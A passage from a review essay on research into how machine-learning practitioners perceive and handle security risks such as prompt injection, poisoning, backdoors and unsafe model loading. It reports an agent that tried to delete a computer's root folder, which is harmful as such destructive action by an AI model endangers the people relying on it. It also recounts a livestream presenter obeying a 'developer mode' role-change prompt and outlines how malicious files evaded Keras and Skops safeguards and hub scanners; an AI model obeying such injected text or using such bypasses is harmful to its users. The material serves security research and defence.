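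The three studies contain much less about pre-trained models. None of them reports how participants chose or checked a model that someone else had trained, which Jiang and colleagues asked about in a separate interview study in 2023. They do show a general reliance on suppliers. When Mink and colleagues asked how participants would defend a model, many said they would look for a ready-made solution, such as a Python package or a function in Google's cloud. This is reasonable, since few people can write such defences themselves, but these solutions come from the same supply chain that may be a source of risk. Participants did not say how they would decide which package to trust.

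### Builders of agents

Many practitioners now build products on language models, and users or other outsiders can attack these products by writing to them. In prompt injection, someone puts instructions into text that the model reads, such as a message or a web page, and the model follows them instead of the developer's. Two interview studies from June 2026 asked very different groups of agent developers about risks like this.

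In *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 independent developers in China, who built agents alone or in small groups outside any company. The researchers recruited most of them on the social networks Rednote and WeChat. Only one had a background in security or privacy. The interviews averaged 40 minutes and covered the risks developers saw in their own agents, what they did about those risks and what held them back.

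Only one developer brought up prompt injection without being asked. Eleven were unaware of threats such as evasion or the reverse engineering of models, even when the interviewers named them. Many worried about their agents, but mostly about false or harmful answers, which they counted as security problems. This resembles the confusion that Bieringer and colleagues found, except that these developers mixed up attacks with the model's own faults.

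The developers were slightly more aware of security risks than the paper's summary suggests. Sixteen mentioned risks that appear in Google's published framework for AI security, and eight recognised that people could attack an agent, for example with crafted prompts. One had watched a viewer type "developer mode" into the live comments of a digital presenter, tell it that it was now a cat and order it to meow 100 times, which it immediately began to do.

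For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who had all worked on reducing risks in an agent product. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their own product and explained the order. They then drew a bow-tie diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, with the risk in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. They added the measures they had taken against each cause and consequence. Like Bieringer and colleagues' whiteboard, the diagram got participants to describe a particular system in detail, but it started from a risk they already knew.

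These developers knew much more about what could go wrong. Fourteen talked about agents leaking confidential or personal information, and ten about harm to the tools and data that an agent can reach. One developer said their team's agent had alarmed IBM's security staff by trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer. The same developer had found during testing that an attacker could take over the agent and, through it, the whole machine.

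Developers did not always act on the risks they knew about. When they explained their rankings, they talked mostly about whether the agent would do its task well, whether people would use it, and whether the company might break a regulation. Twenty-two said that protective measures added engineering costs, and 12 described a trade-off with the agent's performance. The most dependable way to make an agent safer was often to give it fewer tools or less freedom, which also made it less useful. Many other measures relied on a second language model to check the first, and 17 developers worried that these checks were unreliable too.

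A study of privacy supports the same conclusion. For *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe between June and August 2024. The participants were generally aware of the available protections but reported very little use of them, apart from a few such as anonymising data. They had received the full interview guide in advance, so some may have read up on the subject and seemed more knowledgeable than they were, but that would not explain why they used so few of the protections.

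Practitioners have continued to leave security to others. Mink and colleagues' participants held the security team responsible, and 15 of the IBM developers said parts of the problem belonged to other teams or were outside their job. The independent developers had no colleagues to hold responsible, so ten of them passed responsibility to others, such as the platforms they built on or their users. Six did not check outside services because they assumed that reputable ones were secure by default, much as the security analysts of 2020 had assumed about TensorFlow. Twenty-one rarely read a service's formal documents, such as its privacy policy, before using it.

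Security experts, in turn, do not necessarily know much about machine learning. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) interviewed staff who monitor companies for attacks, and first asked them about the problems they saw in using language models. It then presented five risks specific to these models, to account for this possible gap in their knowledge.

Poisoned training data and backdoored weights rarely come up in the two studies of agent developers. An IBM developer worried that a malicious prompt could let someone "poison the tools" an agent uses, but that is a different problem from poisoned training data. One likely reason these attacks rarely come up is that many agent developers never open a model file. Of the 28 independent developers, 13 wrote their own software or connected directly to a provider's model, and eight used platforms that require little or no programming. The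 2026 interviews therefore provide newer evidence on prompt injection, but any account of backdoors still has to rely on earlier, more limited evidence.

### Ignorance or reasonable priority

Mink and colleagues note that researchers have most often explained the lack of defences by a lack of knowledge. Much in the interviews supports this explanation. The engineer who wrongly thought that attackers needed internal access had not knowingly accepted the risk. The 11 independent developers who did not recognise evasion or reverse engineering could not have decided to give these threats a low priority. Prior knowledge of machine-learning security also seems to influence how concerned practitioners are, as Grosse and colleagues found in a survey.

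But a well-informed person might also have left a model undefended. The analyst who put phishing and malware first in 2020 was probably right about where the next attack would come from. Seven of Bieringer and colleagues' 15 participants doubted that anyone had the motive or the ability to attack their models, and one who worked in medicine could not see who would benefit from fooling the system. The researchers suggest that this lack of concern may reflect how rare harmful attacks were. The defences also had drawbacks. According to Mink and colleagues, attackers who know how a defence works have often got around it, and defences with mathematical guarantees tend to reduce accuracy.

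Concern also seems to rise where attacks are common. One participant in Mink and colleagues' study worked on military intelligence and reported seeing attacks on models "all the time". Their team treated protection as a requirement, even though clients often did not ask for it. The team also had to persuade companies supplying data that the threat was real.

Ignorance alone explains the IBM and European studies least well, because their participants knew about many of the risks but acted on few, or only some, of them. But both samples probably contain unusually well-informed people. IBM had an internal ethics board and tools for overseeing AI, and the researchers selected developers who had already dealt with risks. Zhang and colleagues' participants had none of this support, and developers like them may be much more common.

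To judge that attacks are rare, a developer needs some way of noticing them, and none of Mink and colleagues' 21 participants was looking for them. The company that had "not observed" much poisoning may have had none or may have missed it. Developers can rely on other people's incident records instead, but these are likely to omit backdoors too.

Rare attacks can also deserve a high priority if they would do enough damage, so any argument for a low priority has to address likely harm as well as the number of attacks. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software risks, updated its list for language-model applications in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, despite relatively few recorded cases.

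Who would be harmed also matters. The IBM developers gave most weight to risks that threatened the product, which is what their employer pays them to do. If a backdoor mainly hurts people outside the company, ignoring it can be in the developer's interest despite the harm to others. More training would not change that incentive, but a legal duty or a demand from customers might. Eleven IBM developers said they ranked risks partly by the consequences of breaking regulations, and one of Mink and colleagues' participants had taken security courses only because clients required them.

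One way to separate the two explanations would be to tell practitioners about an attack and see what they do afterwards. The interviews did part of this unintentionally. Some of Mink and colleagues' participants wanted to learn more after hearing a definition, while others still considered security outside their field. Several of Bieringer and colleagues' participants asked about defences after the interview. But neither team reports following up to find out whether anyone had changed their system.

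Without such a follow-up, the most plausible reading is that each explanation fits different people. A clear description of how attackers construct adversarial examples might have been enough for the engineer with the exposed models, but it would not have helped an IBM developer whose agent depended on another team's tool. That developer knew the tool's code contained a vulnerability, but the other team did not consider it a priority, so the developer's own team had to look for a workaround.

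## Surveys: how common awareness and concern are

Questionnaires reach more people than interviews, so they can show how common awareness is and whether concern correlates with training, experience or company size. Three surveys from between 2020 and 2023 provide most of the evidence. They cover today's agent builders less well than people who train and fine-tune models.

### How many have heard of the attacks

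Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, ran an online questionnaire from July to October 2020, which they advertised mainly on social media. Of the 1,471 people who clicked on the link, 94 completed the questionnaire. The researchers removed students and analysed the remaining 83 responses.

The questionnaire named and briefly explained four attacks, including poisoning and evasion. Of the 83 practitioners, 24% had not heard of any, though each attack was known to more than half. Between 10% and 20% had practical experience with an attack, which the paper inconsistently describes as defending against the attack in one place and carrying it out in another. Awareness may be lower among other groups, since most respondents in Oh and colleagues' survey about coding assistants had not heard of poisoning.

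Boenisch and colleagues also combined answers about attacks and defences into an awareness score from 0 to 1. The median was 0.39, and they describe awareness as relatively low. But 0 and 1 are set by the least and most aware people in the sample, so the score only measures awareness relative to other participants. The 24% figure is better evidence that awareness was low.

The score is more useful for comparing participants. Awareness rose with years of machine-learning experience (a correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People who built their own models or tools also scored higher than those who only applied existing ones. Scores did not differ measurably by academic degree, company size, or how important participants thought it was to secure their models. Sixty-five percent called securing their models important or very important, but some of them may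 have said so because the introduction told them the survey was about security and privacy awareness.

Only 30% had learned about the subject at university, while most had picked it up through practice or self-study. Up to half had put in place ordinary protections such as access control, but few had used defences made specifically for models. One participant relied on cloud providers and wrote, "I hope their default security support is enough".

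### Who chooses to answer

People who choose to fill in a questionnaire may differ from those who don't, a problem called self-selection. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) saw some of this while recruiting 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Nine other people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had no exposure to the topic or did not find it relevant to their area. The researchers also recruited in an online community for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing and defending models. Members of that community presumably know more about attacks than most practitioners.

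Neither team paid participants, because money can attract people who click through a survey without reading it. Boenisch and colleagues accepted that this might give them too many participants already interested in security. Awareness among practitioners is therefore probably lower than these surveys suggest.

A larger sample does not correct for non-random recruitment. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners and calculated a margin of error of around 6 percentage points. That margin would be right for a random sample of all practitioners, but they recruited through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities, including one for machine-learning security. No formula can measure how far that shifts the results.

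### What practitioners worry about

In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues first asked participants to describe their most pressing security challenges, without mentioning any particular attack. They labelled 21 of the concerns as attacks on machine learning, including seven about poisoning. Another 35 were about ordinary security, such as controlling who can log in, and 52 were about data, often described only vaguely, as in "data leak". One participant said that traditional attacks "still seem to be most prevalent".

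Participants then read descriptions of five attacks, with the attacks' names left out, and rated each attack's relevance to their work on a four-point scale. The researchers added a made-up sixth attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes a model that has not been trained yet. Some participants rated it as relevant, which probably means they were inclined to call any threat relevant, but its average rating was far below those of the real attacks.

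| Attack | Average rating (higher is more relevant) | Most common reason for thinking it relevant | Most common reason for dismissing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.37 | It matters for this application | Outsiders cannot reach the data |
| Evasion | 1.99 | It would harm the model's performance | Outsiders cannot reach the data |
| Backdoor | 1.76 | Not analysed | Not analysed |
| Membership inference | 1.71 | It would be a data breach | It does not matter for this use |
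| Model stealing | 1.71 | It would cost the company intellectual property | It does not matter for this use |
| Invented attack | 0.26 | Not analysed | Not analysed |

Poisoning ranked first, as it did when Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed companies in 2020. But it was also the first attack on every questionnaire, and Grosse and colleagues suspect that participants grew tired as they went on. The differences between the other four real attacks were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also converted replies that gave no rating into numbers and included them in the averages, so a low average may partly mean that participants did not understand the description.

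The reasons people gave are more informative than the ranking. Those who dismissed an attack often pointed to facts about their own system, such as training data that came from clinical studies they ran themselves. This supports the view that some practitioners leave models undefended after thinking about the risk. Others had misunderstood the risk. Five of the replies dismissing evasion were about the quality of the training data, which an attacker does not need to tamper with. Six people who considered evasion relevant saw it as an ordinary fault in the model, not a security problem.

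### What goes together with concern

Grosse and colleagues found that knowledge was the factor most broadly associated with concern. The 40 participants who had taken a lecture or intensive course on adversarial machine learning rated all five real attacks as more relevant than the other 99 did. Poisoning, for example, averaged 2.88 among trained participants and 2.17 among the rest. Training may have raised concern, but people who were already worried may also have been more likely to take a course. Untrained participants may also have skipped more ratings, which could have lowered their averages.

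Participants who expected to be attacked within a year were more concerned about poisoning and evasion. Those who said someone had already got around one of their systems were not measurably more concerned about any attack, but they reported more protective measures. Companies that had used machine learning longer also had more protective measures in place.

The researchers also found that company size, industry, experience with machine learning in production, job role and knowledge did not predict who had experienced such an incident. This is weak evidence that attackers strike at random, because only 24 participants reported an incident, and most of the incidents they described, such as cryptocurrency mining and data breaches, were not clearly attacks on a model. The study could easily have missed a factor that makes models more likely to be attacked.

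### Correcting for many tests

Surveys make it easy to test dozens of relationships, and some will look real by chance. Researchers usually judge a relationship by its p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if no relationship existed. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if this is below 0.05. A single test of a relationship that does not exist therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With k independent tests, the chance of at least one is

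1 − 0.95^k

This comes to about 26% for six tests and 94% for 56.

In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues tested seven possible influences on eight features of participants' systems. Because this made 56 tests, they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, and required a p-value below 0.05/56, or about 0.0009. Only four relationships met this threshold. Practitioners with more knowledge of AI, and companies with more experience of using it, took less of their training and test data from public sources. Knowledge of security was not measurably related to any of the eight features.

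Bonferroni is strict and misses real effects when there are many tests. Boenisch and colleagues used a milder method, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with twice that, and so on. The last p-value that falls within its limit is treated as significant, along with all the smaller ones. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm.

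Whether and how a paper corrects for multiple tests can change its findings. In the 2022 survey, the 15 participants from IT security companies seemed more concerned than others about backdoors (p = 0.002), evasion (p = 0.02) and membership inference (p = 0.026), but not about poisoning (p = 0.06) or model stealing (p = 0.42). Grosse and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05 for each test. A Bonferroni correction for five tests lowers the threshold to 0.01, and only the backdoor result remains significant. With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the results for backdoors, evasion and membership inference all remain significant.

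### Six tests on twelve people

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, recruited partly at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. They tested whether work experience or education in security, machine learning or privacy was related to concern about attacks, and reported significant results for work experience in security, education in security and education in privacy. The Bonferroni threshold for six tests is about 0.008. If the reported p-values are correct, only education in privacy (p = 0.001) would pass.

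That figure is a mistake. The formula printed beside it gives 0.177. The other five figures are not p-values either, as the test of security education shows. Participants had said how relevant they thought security was to machine learning, which is not quite the same as being concerned about attacks:

| | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but not interdependent |
|---|---|---|---|
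| Education in security | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| No education in security | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers used Fisher's exact test, a test for small samples. It keeps the row and column totals fixed and calculates how often chance alone would produce a table at least this uneven. There are 792 ways to pick the five people without a security education from the 12. Of these, 28 produce exactly this table, which gives 28/792, or 0.035, the figure in the paper. But a p-value also has to include every other table that is as unlikely or less likely, which brings the total to 57 of the 792, or 0.07.

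Repeating the full test on all six of the paper's tables gives very different results from the published ones:

| Background | Published figure | Probability of the exact table | p-value from the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in security | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
| Work in machine learning | 0.101 | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Work in privacy | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.43 |
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
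| Education in machine learning | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.73 |

None of the six results is statistically significant, even without a correction. Kakkad and colleagues describe an "expertise effect" that makes people with a security background more likely to think about security in machine learning, but their result for security education is in the opposite direction. Only one of the seven people with a security education called security in machine learning extremely relevant, compared with three of the five without. Training may well increase concern, but the larger 2022 survey is much better evidence for it. Kakkad and colleagues also misreport earlier work, describing the 83 questionnaires that Boenisch and colleagues analysed as interviews with 72 people.

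Kakkad and colleagues tried to teach 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University about poisoning through capture-the-flag exercises, in which players attack a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Ten of the students specialised in information security and two in AI. The first exercise introduced a model that learns from what users type, and 12 students solved it. In the second, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it would confuse one product with another. Nobody managed it in the 15 minutes allowed, though about half said afterwards that the time was sufficient.

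After the exercises, more students disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more thought such exercises were a good way to learn about machine learning. These results are encouraging, but the students were security enthusiasts giving their opinions to the people who had built the exercises. The researchers did not test what the students had learned or compare them with a group taught in another way.

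### How many have been attacked

Practitioners' reports of attacks depend heavily on what they count as one. In the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked whether participants had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems, and 24 of the 139 said yes. The researchers then read their descriptions of the most serious case:

- **Attacks on machine learning (5 people).** Three described evasion, including job applicants who adapted what they sent to a recruitment system. The other two described poisoning. One reported that workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.
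- **Data breaches (6).** These may or may not have involved a model.
- **Ordinary attacks (4).** In two of these, intruders stole computing power, in at least one case to mine cryptocurrency.
- **Unclear (9).** These participants gave no description or one too vague to classify.

Even the five attacks on machine learning are uncertain. Two concerned autonomous vehicles that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. Kakkad and colleagues asked more broadly whether participants had encountered a security issue related to machine learning during a project, and a much higher share said yes.

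| What counts | Survey | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Any security issue related to machine learning in a project | Kakkad and colleagues | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Any "circumvention" of an AI system | Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 24 of 139 (17.3%) |
| A description that fits an attack on machine learning | Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 5 of 139 (3.6%) |
| The same, leaving out cases of doubtful intent | Grosse and colleagues, 2022 | 3 of 139 (2.2%) |

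Sampling error is also large. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 8% for 5 of 139, and 15% to 72% for 5 of 12.

None of these percentages is an incidence rate, which counts new cases in a known population over a fixed period. The question about circumventions had no time limit, so someone with ten years in the field had more years to report on than a newcomer. The percentages are of people rather than systems, so two colleagues could have reported the same event. Up to 35 participants were academics without industry experience, who may not have had a deployed system that could be attacked. Participants described only their most serious case, so the eight who had experienced more than four circumventions may have left out attacks on models.

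The biggest gap in the survey data is attacks that nobody noticed. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers spread evenly around 50, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to analyse.

Researchers can also collect incidents instead of surveying people. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, compiled a database of 32 AI security incidents and found that many resulted from neglect of established good practice in security and privacy. *Position* (2024), a proposal for how to report such incidents, includes varied cases, such as malicious software dependencies, evaded malware detectors and manipulated search results. These collections give more detail about each case than a survey can, but they don't count the systems that were not attacked, so they cannot provide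 a rate either.

### What attackers can reach

Since reports of attacks are so unreliable, it helps to ask how many systems an attacker could reach. To find this out, the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what access outsiders had to their data and models, and compared the answers with the assumptions in academic papers on attacks. The researchers recruited people who worked directly with models or data and excluded those who only used tools such as ChatGPT.

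Outsiders usually had much less access than the papers assume. Only 6.6% of participants said that third parties could access their training data, and 4.7% also let third parties send inputs to the finished model, which an attacker must do to use a backdoor. Evasion attacks that require access to the model's weights as well as its inputs were possible in 4.1% of cases, while those that work without the weights were possible in 34.6%.

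In most of the evasion papers in the comparison that limited an attacker's queries, the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000. Only 4.8% of participants had a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, about 16% allowed an unlimited number, and 36.5% allowed no queries.

Attackers can also poison data indirectly, by tampering with a public source before a company collects from it. Of the participants who kept their training data closed to outsiders, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% took more than three quarters of their training data from public sources. Most papers on poisoning and backdoors assume that the attacker alters between 10% and 30% of the data, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that public data least often makes up a share in that range in practice. The questionnaire may have exaggerated how rare such shares are, because its answer options jumped from "10%–15%"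 to "25%–50%", so someone with 20% public data had no correct option to choose.

These figures lend some support to practitioners who think an attack on their model is unlikely. However, they are self-reported, and participants could only describe the routes into their systems that they knew about. They may not have considered third-party models as a route. Among participants, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used none. Of the 32 backdoor papers in the comparison, 12 studied victims who fine-tune a third-party model.

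## How developers choose and load other people's models

About three quarters of the practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed in 2023 used third-party models. Other researchers have asked users of model hubs how they choose a model, what worries them and which safeguards they trust when they load it.

### Where security enters the choice

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, interviewed 12 users of Hugging Face: eight engineers, three technical leads and a data scientist. The researchers had ranked the site's users by how many models they had published and invited 100 of them. The 12 who took part had published between 4 and 2,500 models each, so they probably knew the site better than most people who download from it. From their accounts, the researchers put together a decision process with four stages, which they call reusability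 assessment, model selection, downstream evaluation and model deployment:

1. The developer decides whether to reuse a model at all, given the task, the acceptable size and speed, and the licence. Three interviewees reused models because they lacked the computing power to train their own.
2. The developer settles on an architecture and then on one of the trained models that use it. All the interviewees preferred models from a hub to models from GitHub, where it takes longer to understand the code. One called Hugging Face models "plug and play".
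3. The developer downloads a few candidates, fine-tunes them, tests them on the task and compares the results. If none is good enough, the developer goes back and selects again.
4. The developer deploys the chosen model. This can still fail if the model is too large for the available machines or its documentation is poor.

No stage includes a security check. Developers consider whether to trust a model mostly when selecting it, and they judge this indirectly. Almost all interviewees valued popularity, and most used it to choose a model because they took it as a sign of the community's trust. They also commonly picked models from large companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they believed these companies cleaned their training data carefully.

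As with the licence-plate reader, the testing in the third stage would not reveal a backdoor. It also exposes developers to malicious files, because a developer who tries several models opens files from several strangers before choosing one.

One interviewee would not use a "weird architecture" even if its documented performance was better. This habit may give some protection against backdoors in architecture code, whatever the reason for it.

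When discussing the difficulties of reuse, ten of the 12 interviewees mentioned missing information and nine mentioned models that performed worse than their publishers claimed. Only three brought up security or privacy, although trust was one of the interview's main themes. One of these three did not want to send sensitive data to Hugging Face's servers, which is a separate problem from tampering. Another thought that a model "trained with malicious intents" could do serious real-world harm.

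Developers choose ordinary software packages in much the same way. For *Developer Perceptions on Trusting Software*, ElKochta, Spear and colleagues interviewed seven University of Maryland students who had worked in industry. All seven considered popularity when deciding which packages to trust, and most said they at least occasionally did nothing to make sure a package was secure. Attackers can fake popularity, as whoever impersonated OpenAI's model in May 2026 almost certainly did.

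### What producers and consumers worry about

In April and May 2026, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran a larger survey for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026). They questioned 50 producers, who had published language models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who had used Hugging Face models in software on GitHub. Most producers described themselves as model integrators or researchers, and application developers were the largest group of consumers. Only about 7% of the invited producers and 5% of the invited consumers replied. More than half of the replies came from a second round of invitations, which went only to recently active contributors.

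Participants rated how important ten kinds of information were when they selected a model. The table shows how many called each one critical.

| Information | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 51.2% | 40.3% |
| Which base model it derives from | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| Licence | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| Documentation | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Task label | 31.7% | 19.4% |
| Benchmark results | 22.0% | 26.4% |
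| Download and usage figures | 22.0% | 13.9% |
| Example code | 9.8% | 22.2% |
| Known organisation | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| Likes and other signs of popularity | 2.4% | 8.3% |

Popularity ranks last in this survey, whereas the people Jiang and colleagues interviewed found it the most helpful of the familiar signals. Developers may use download figures to narrow thousands of models down to a few without considering them critical to the final decision. They may also be reluctant to admit that they choose models because they are popular. The survey's list did not include scan results, file format or anything else directly about security, so it can't show how much security matters to developers when they choose a model.

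Security does appear in another question, which asked participants to pick their three main concerns about reusing models.

| Risk | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance does not match claims | 32.0% | 42.1% |
| Hidden biases in outputs | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Data contamination or other problems with the training data | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Results that cannot be reproduced | 28.0% | 25.3% |
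| Security flaws in the weights or code | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| Dependence on unmaintained models | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Incomplete or unclear documentation | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Undocumented dependence on other models | 16.0% | 6.3% |
| Licence violations | 14.0% | 23.2% |
| Origin of the dataset | 12.0% | 9.5% |
| Unexpectedly high computing costs | 10.0% | 15.8% |

Security ties for fifth among producers (11 people, 22.0%) and ranks seventh among consumers (18 people, 18.9%). The difference in percentages means little because the counts are so small.

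Both figures are probably too low, because they are shares of everyone in the survey, including people who may have skipped the question. If everyone had made three choices, there would have been 150 from the producers and 285 from the consumers, but the percentages imply only 119 and 211. If people who skipped the question account for all the missing choices, about a quarter of those who answered in each group put security among their top three concerns. Some participants may also have been thinking of poisoning when they chose "data contamination", though the term often refers to test questions that have leaked into the training data.

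Even people who worry about tampering seldom check for it. Most published models derive from another model, and the survey asked how participants verified that base model. Most often, they read the hub's tags and descriptions, as 60.0% of producers and 40.0% of consumers did. Only 24.0% of producers and 14.7% of consumers audited the model by hand or inspected its weights. Nearly half of the producers (48.0%) relied on the reputation of the organisation behind the base model, although few had said that a known organisation was critical when selecting a model.

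### How a setting's name changes people's comfort

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) studied how people load models in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They advertised a survey on social media and approached professionals in universities and industry directly, without saying that it was about security. Of the 62 people who completed it, 53 had loaded or shared models, and the researchers analysed only their answers. Thirty-three of them specialised in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity and 11 in related fields such as data science and robotics.

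Participants saw four short Python scripts that load a shared model. Two used the Keras framework and differed only in whether the safe_mode setting was on. This setting blocks some of the code that a Keras file can contain. The other two used PyTorch, one with the weights_only setting on and one with it off. When it is on, PyTorch reads little more than the model's numbers, and the developer has to get the code that defines the model separately. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be with each script and explained any discomfort.

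| Script | Average comfort | Worried that the file could run arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe_mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83.0%) |
| Keras, safe_mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15.1%) |
| PyTorch, weights_only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (52.8%) |
| PyTorch, weights_only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (24.5%) |

Digregorio and colleagues compared each person's two ratings with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether increases outweigh decreases by more than chance would explain. The effect of safe_mode was large (0.87, where the maximum is 1) and very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 3.14 × 10⁻⁹). The effect of weights_only was smaller (0.42) but still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0054).

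The most worrying result is arguably the one for the two unprotected scripts. Both allow a file to run any code, yet 44 people worried about this with Keras and only 28 with PyTorch. One likely reason is that the name of the Keras setting, "safe_mode=False", signals a safety risk, while PyTorch's "weights_only=False" sounds like a technical detail. But the frameworks differ in other ways, and some participants may have been more used to PyTorch, so the survey does not prove that the names caused the difference.

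The survey also didn't test a script that omitted the safe mode setting, so it can't show how much of the gap in the Keras ratings came from reassurance at seeing safe mode on and how much from alarm at seeing it off. Many developers never see the setting, because Keras turns it on by default.

Cybersecurity specialists were more sceptical than the other participants. With safe_mode on, four of the nine specialists (44%) still worried about arbitrary code, compared with four of the other 44 participants (9%), though the groups were small.

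Thirty-nine of the 53 participants (73.6%) said that using a hub with built-in security scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable.

### What the safeguards missed

In the same project, Digregorio and colleagues examined the safeguards themselves and found six previously unknown flaws. All six let a malicious file run code of the attacker's choice when someone loaded it. Three were in Keras:

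- A model file could make Keras run ordinary Python functions that had nothing to do with models. Keras 3.9 fixed this by allowing only functions from a list of trusted modules.
- The researchers got round this fix with functions from inside Keras, which could turn safe mode off while the file was loading.
- With files in an older format, Keras accepted the instruction to use safe mode and then ignored it without any warning.

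The Keras developers fixed the last flaw too, although Google's security team had earlier declined to treat it as needing a fix. The team told the researchers that it no longer regarded safe_mode as a security boundary and that the setting had "maybe a poor name".

The other three flaws were in Skops, a library for saving and loading scikit-learn models. Skops lists any unfamiliar components in a file and asks the user to approve them. Two of the flaws let a file show harmless-looking components for approval and then use dangerous ones, so even a user who read the list carefully would have missed the attack.

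The evidence that people trusted a broken safeguard applies only to safe_mode, because the survey did not ask about Skops and the researchers reported no flaw in PyTorch's weights_only setting. With weights_only, the remaining danger is mainly in the separate script that defines the model, which may also come from a stranger, so the 13 participants who still worried about that script had good reason to.

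Several weeks after the six flaws had become public, the researchers tested the scanners by uploading six files, each exploiting one of the flaws, with Hugging Face's permission. Hugging Face's overall label was "Unsafe" for three files and "Safe" for two, and the sixth never received a label because a scanner did not finish. The two files marked "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. The site based that label on one scanner's result of "No issue" and another's of "not a model". The site also labelled a harmless Keras model "Unsafe" because it contained a type of layer that can carry code.

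### Whether it is a mistake to trust a label

Digregorio and colleagues call participants' trust in safe_mode misplaced and a serious security issue in itself. That is true of the participants who thought the setting ruled out malicious code. But participants were right that loading a file with safe_mode on is safer than with it off, and the survey did not ask what they would do next. Someone who gave the script eight out of ten might still open the file only in an isolated environment.

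Their confidence was also reasonable given what was publicly known. Before this research, the main public database of software flaws had no entry for safe_mode. Specialists had to work through the source code of Keras and Skops by hand to find the flaws, which a developer trying out five models in an afternoon cannot do. Developers rely on labels instead, as people do with food and electrical goods.

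Trusting a safety label is a sensible way to choose between two settings or two otherwise similar models. It becomes a mistake when the label replaces other easy precautions, for example when a developer sees that a hub has labeled an unknown publisher's file "Safe" and so opens it on a computer that holds company passwords.

The "Safe" label on the two Skops files is harder to defend than the name safe_mode, because safe mode did block some attacks, while no scanner had been able to examine these files properly. Users had no easy way of knowing this, and the hub could have informed them with almost no effort by using a label such as "format not supported".

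### Who should do the checking

Users are poorly placed to take on most of the responsibility for security. Few of them inspect models, and the flaws in Skops show that even careful users depend on the software to display the right information. Framework developers can do much more, because one fix protects everyone who installs it. But many people don't update. In the three weeks after Keras 3.9 came out, it was the most downloaded version, but a version from 2023 was second, with 1.1 million downloads. Many of those downloads were probably automatic, so the number of people still using the old version is uncertain.

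A format that allows only a fixed list of operations gives attackers fewer options, but it can't store every model that researchers invent. ONNX, for example, is suitable for running a finished model but much less so for training it further.

Hubs can examine a file before anyone downloads it, and they choose the wording of their labels. The fairest division of responsibility is probably for frameworks to default to the restrictive setting and give risky settings names that sound risky, and for hubs to state which checks they have made. Users would then make only the decisions that no one else can make for them, such as whether they need an unknown publisher's model and which machine to open it on.

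Some companies take even these decisions away from individual developers. ElKochta and colleagues' interviewees described internal stores of approved software and review teams that approve packages. One interviewee, whose employer was not a technology company, had neither. This interviewee's group discussed new packages at weekly meetings, but mainly to decide whether it needed them.

Companies have begun to treat models similarly, according to practitioners at meetings of the Secure Software Supply Chain Center (S3C2), a group of researchers at American universities. A rule against revealing who said what encourages people at the meetings to speak openly. The published summaries seldom give the number of participants who shared a view, and attendees are already interested in supply-chain security.

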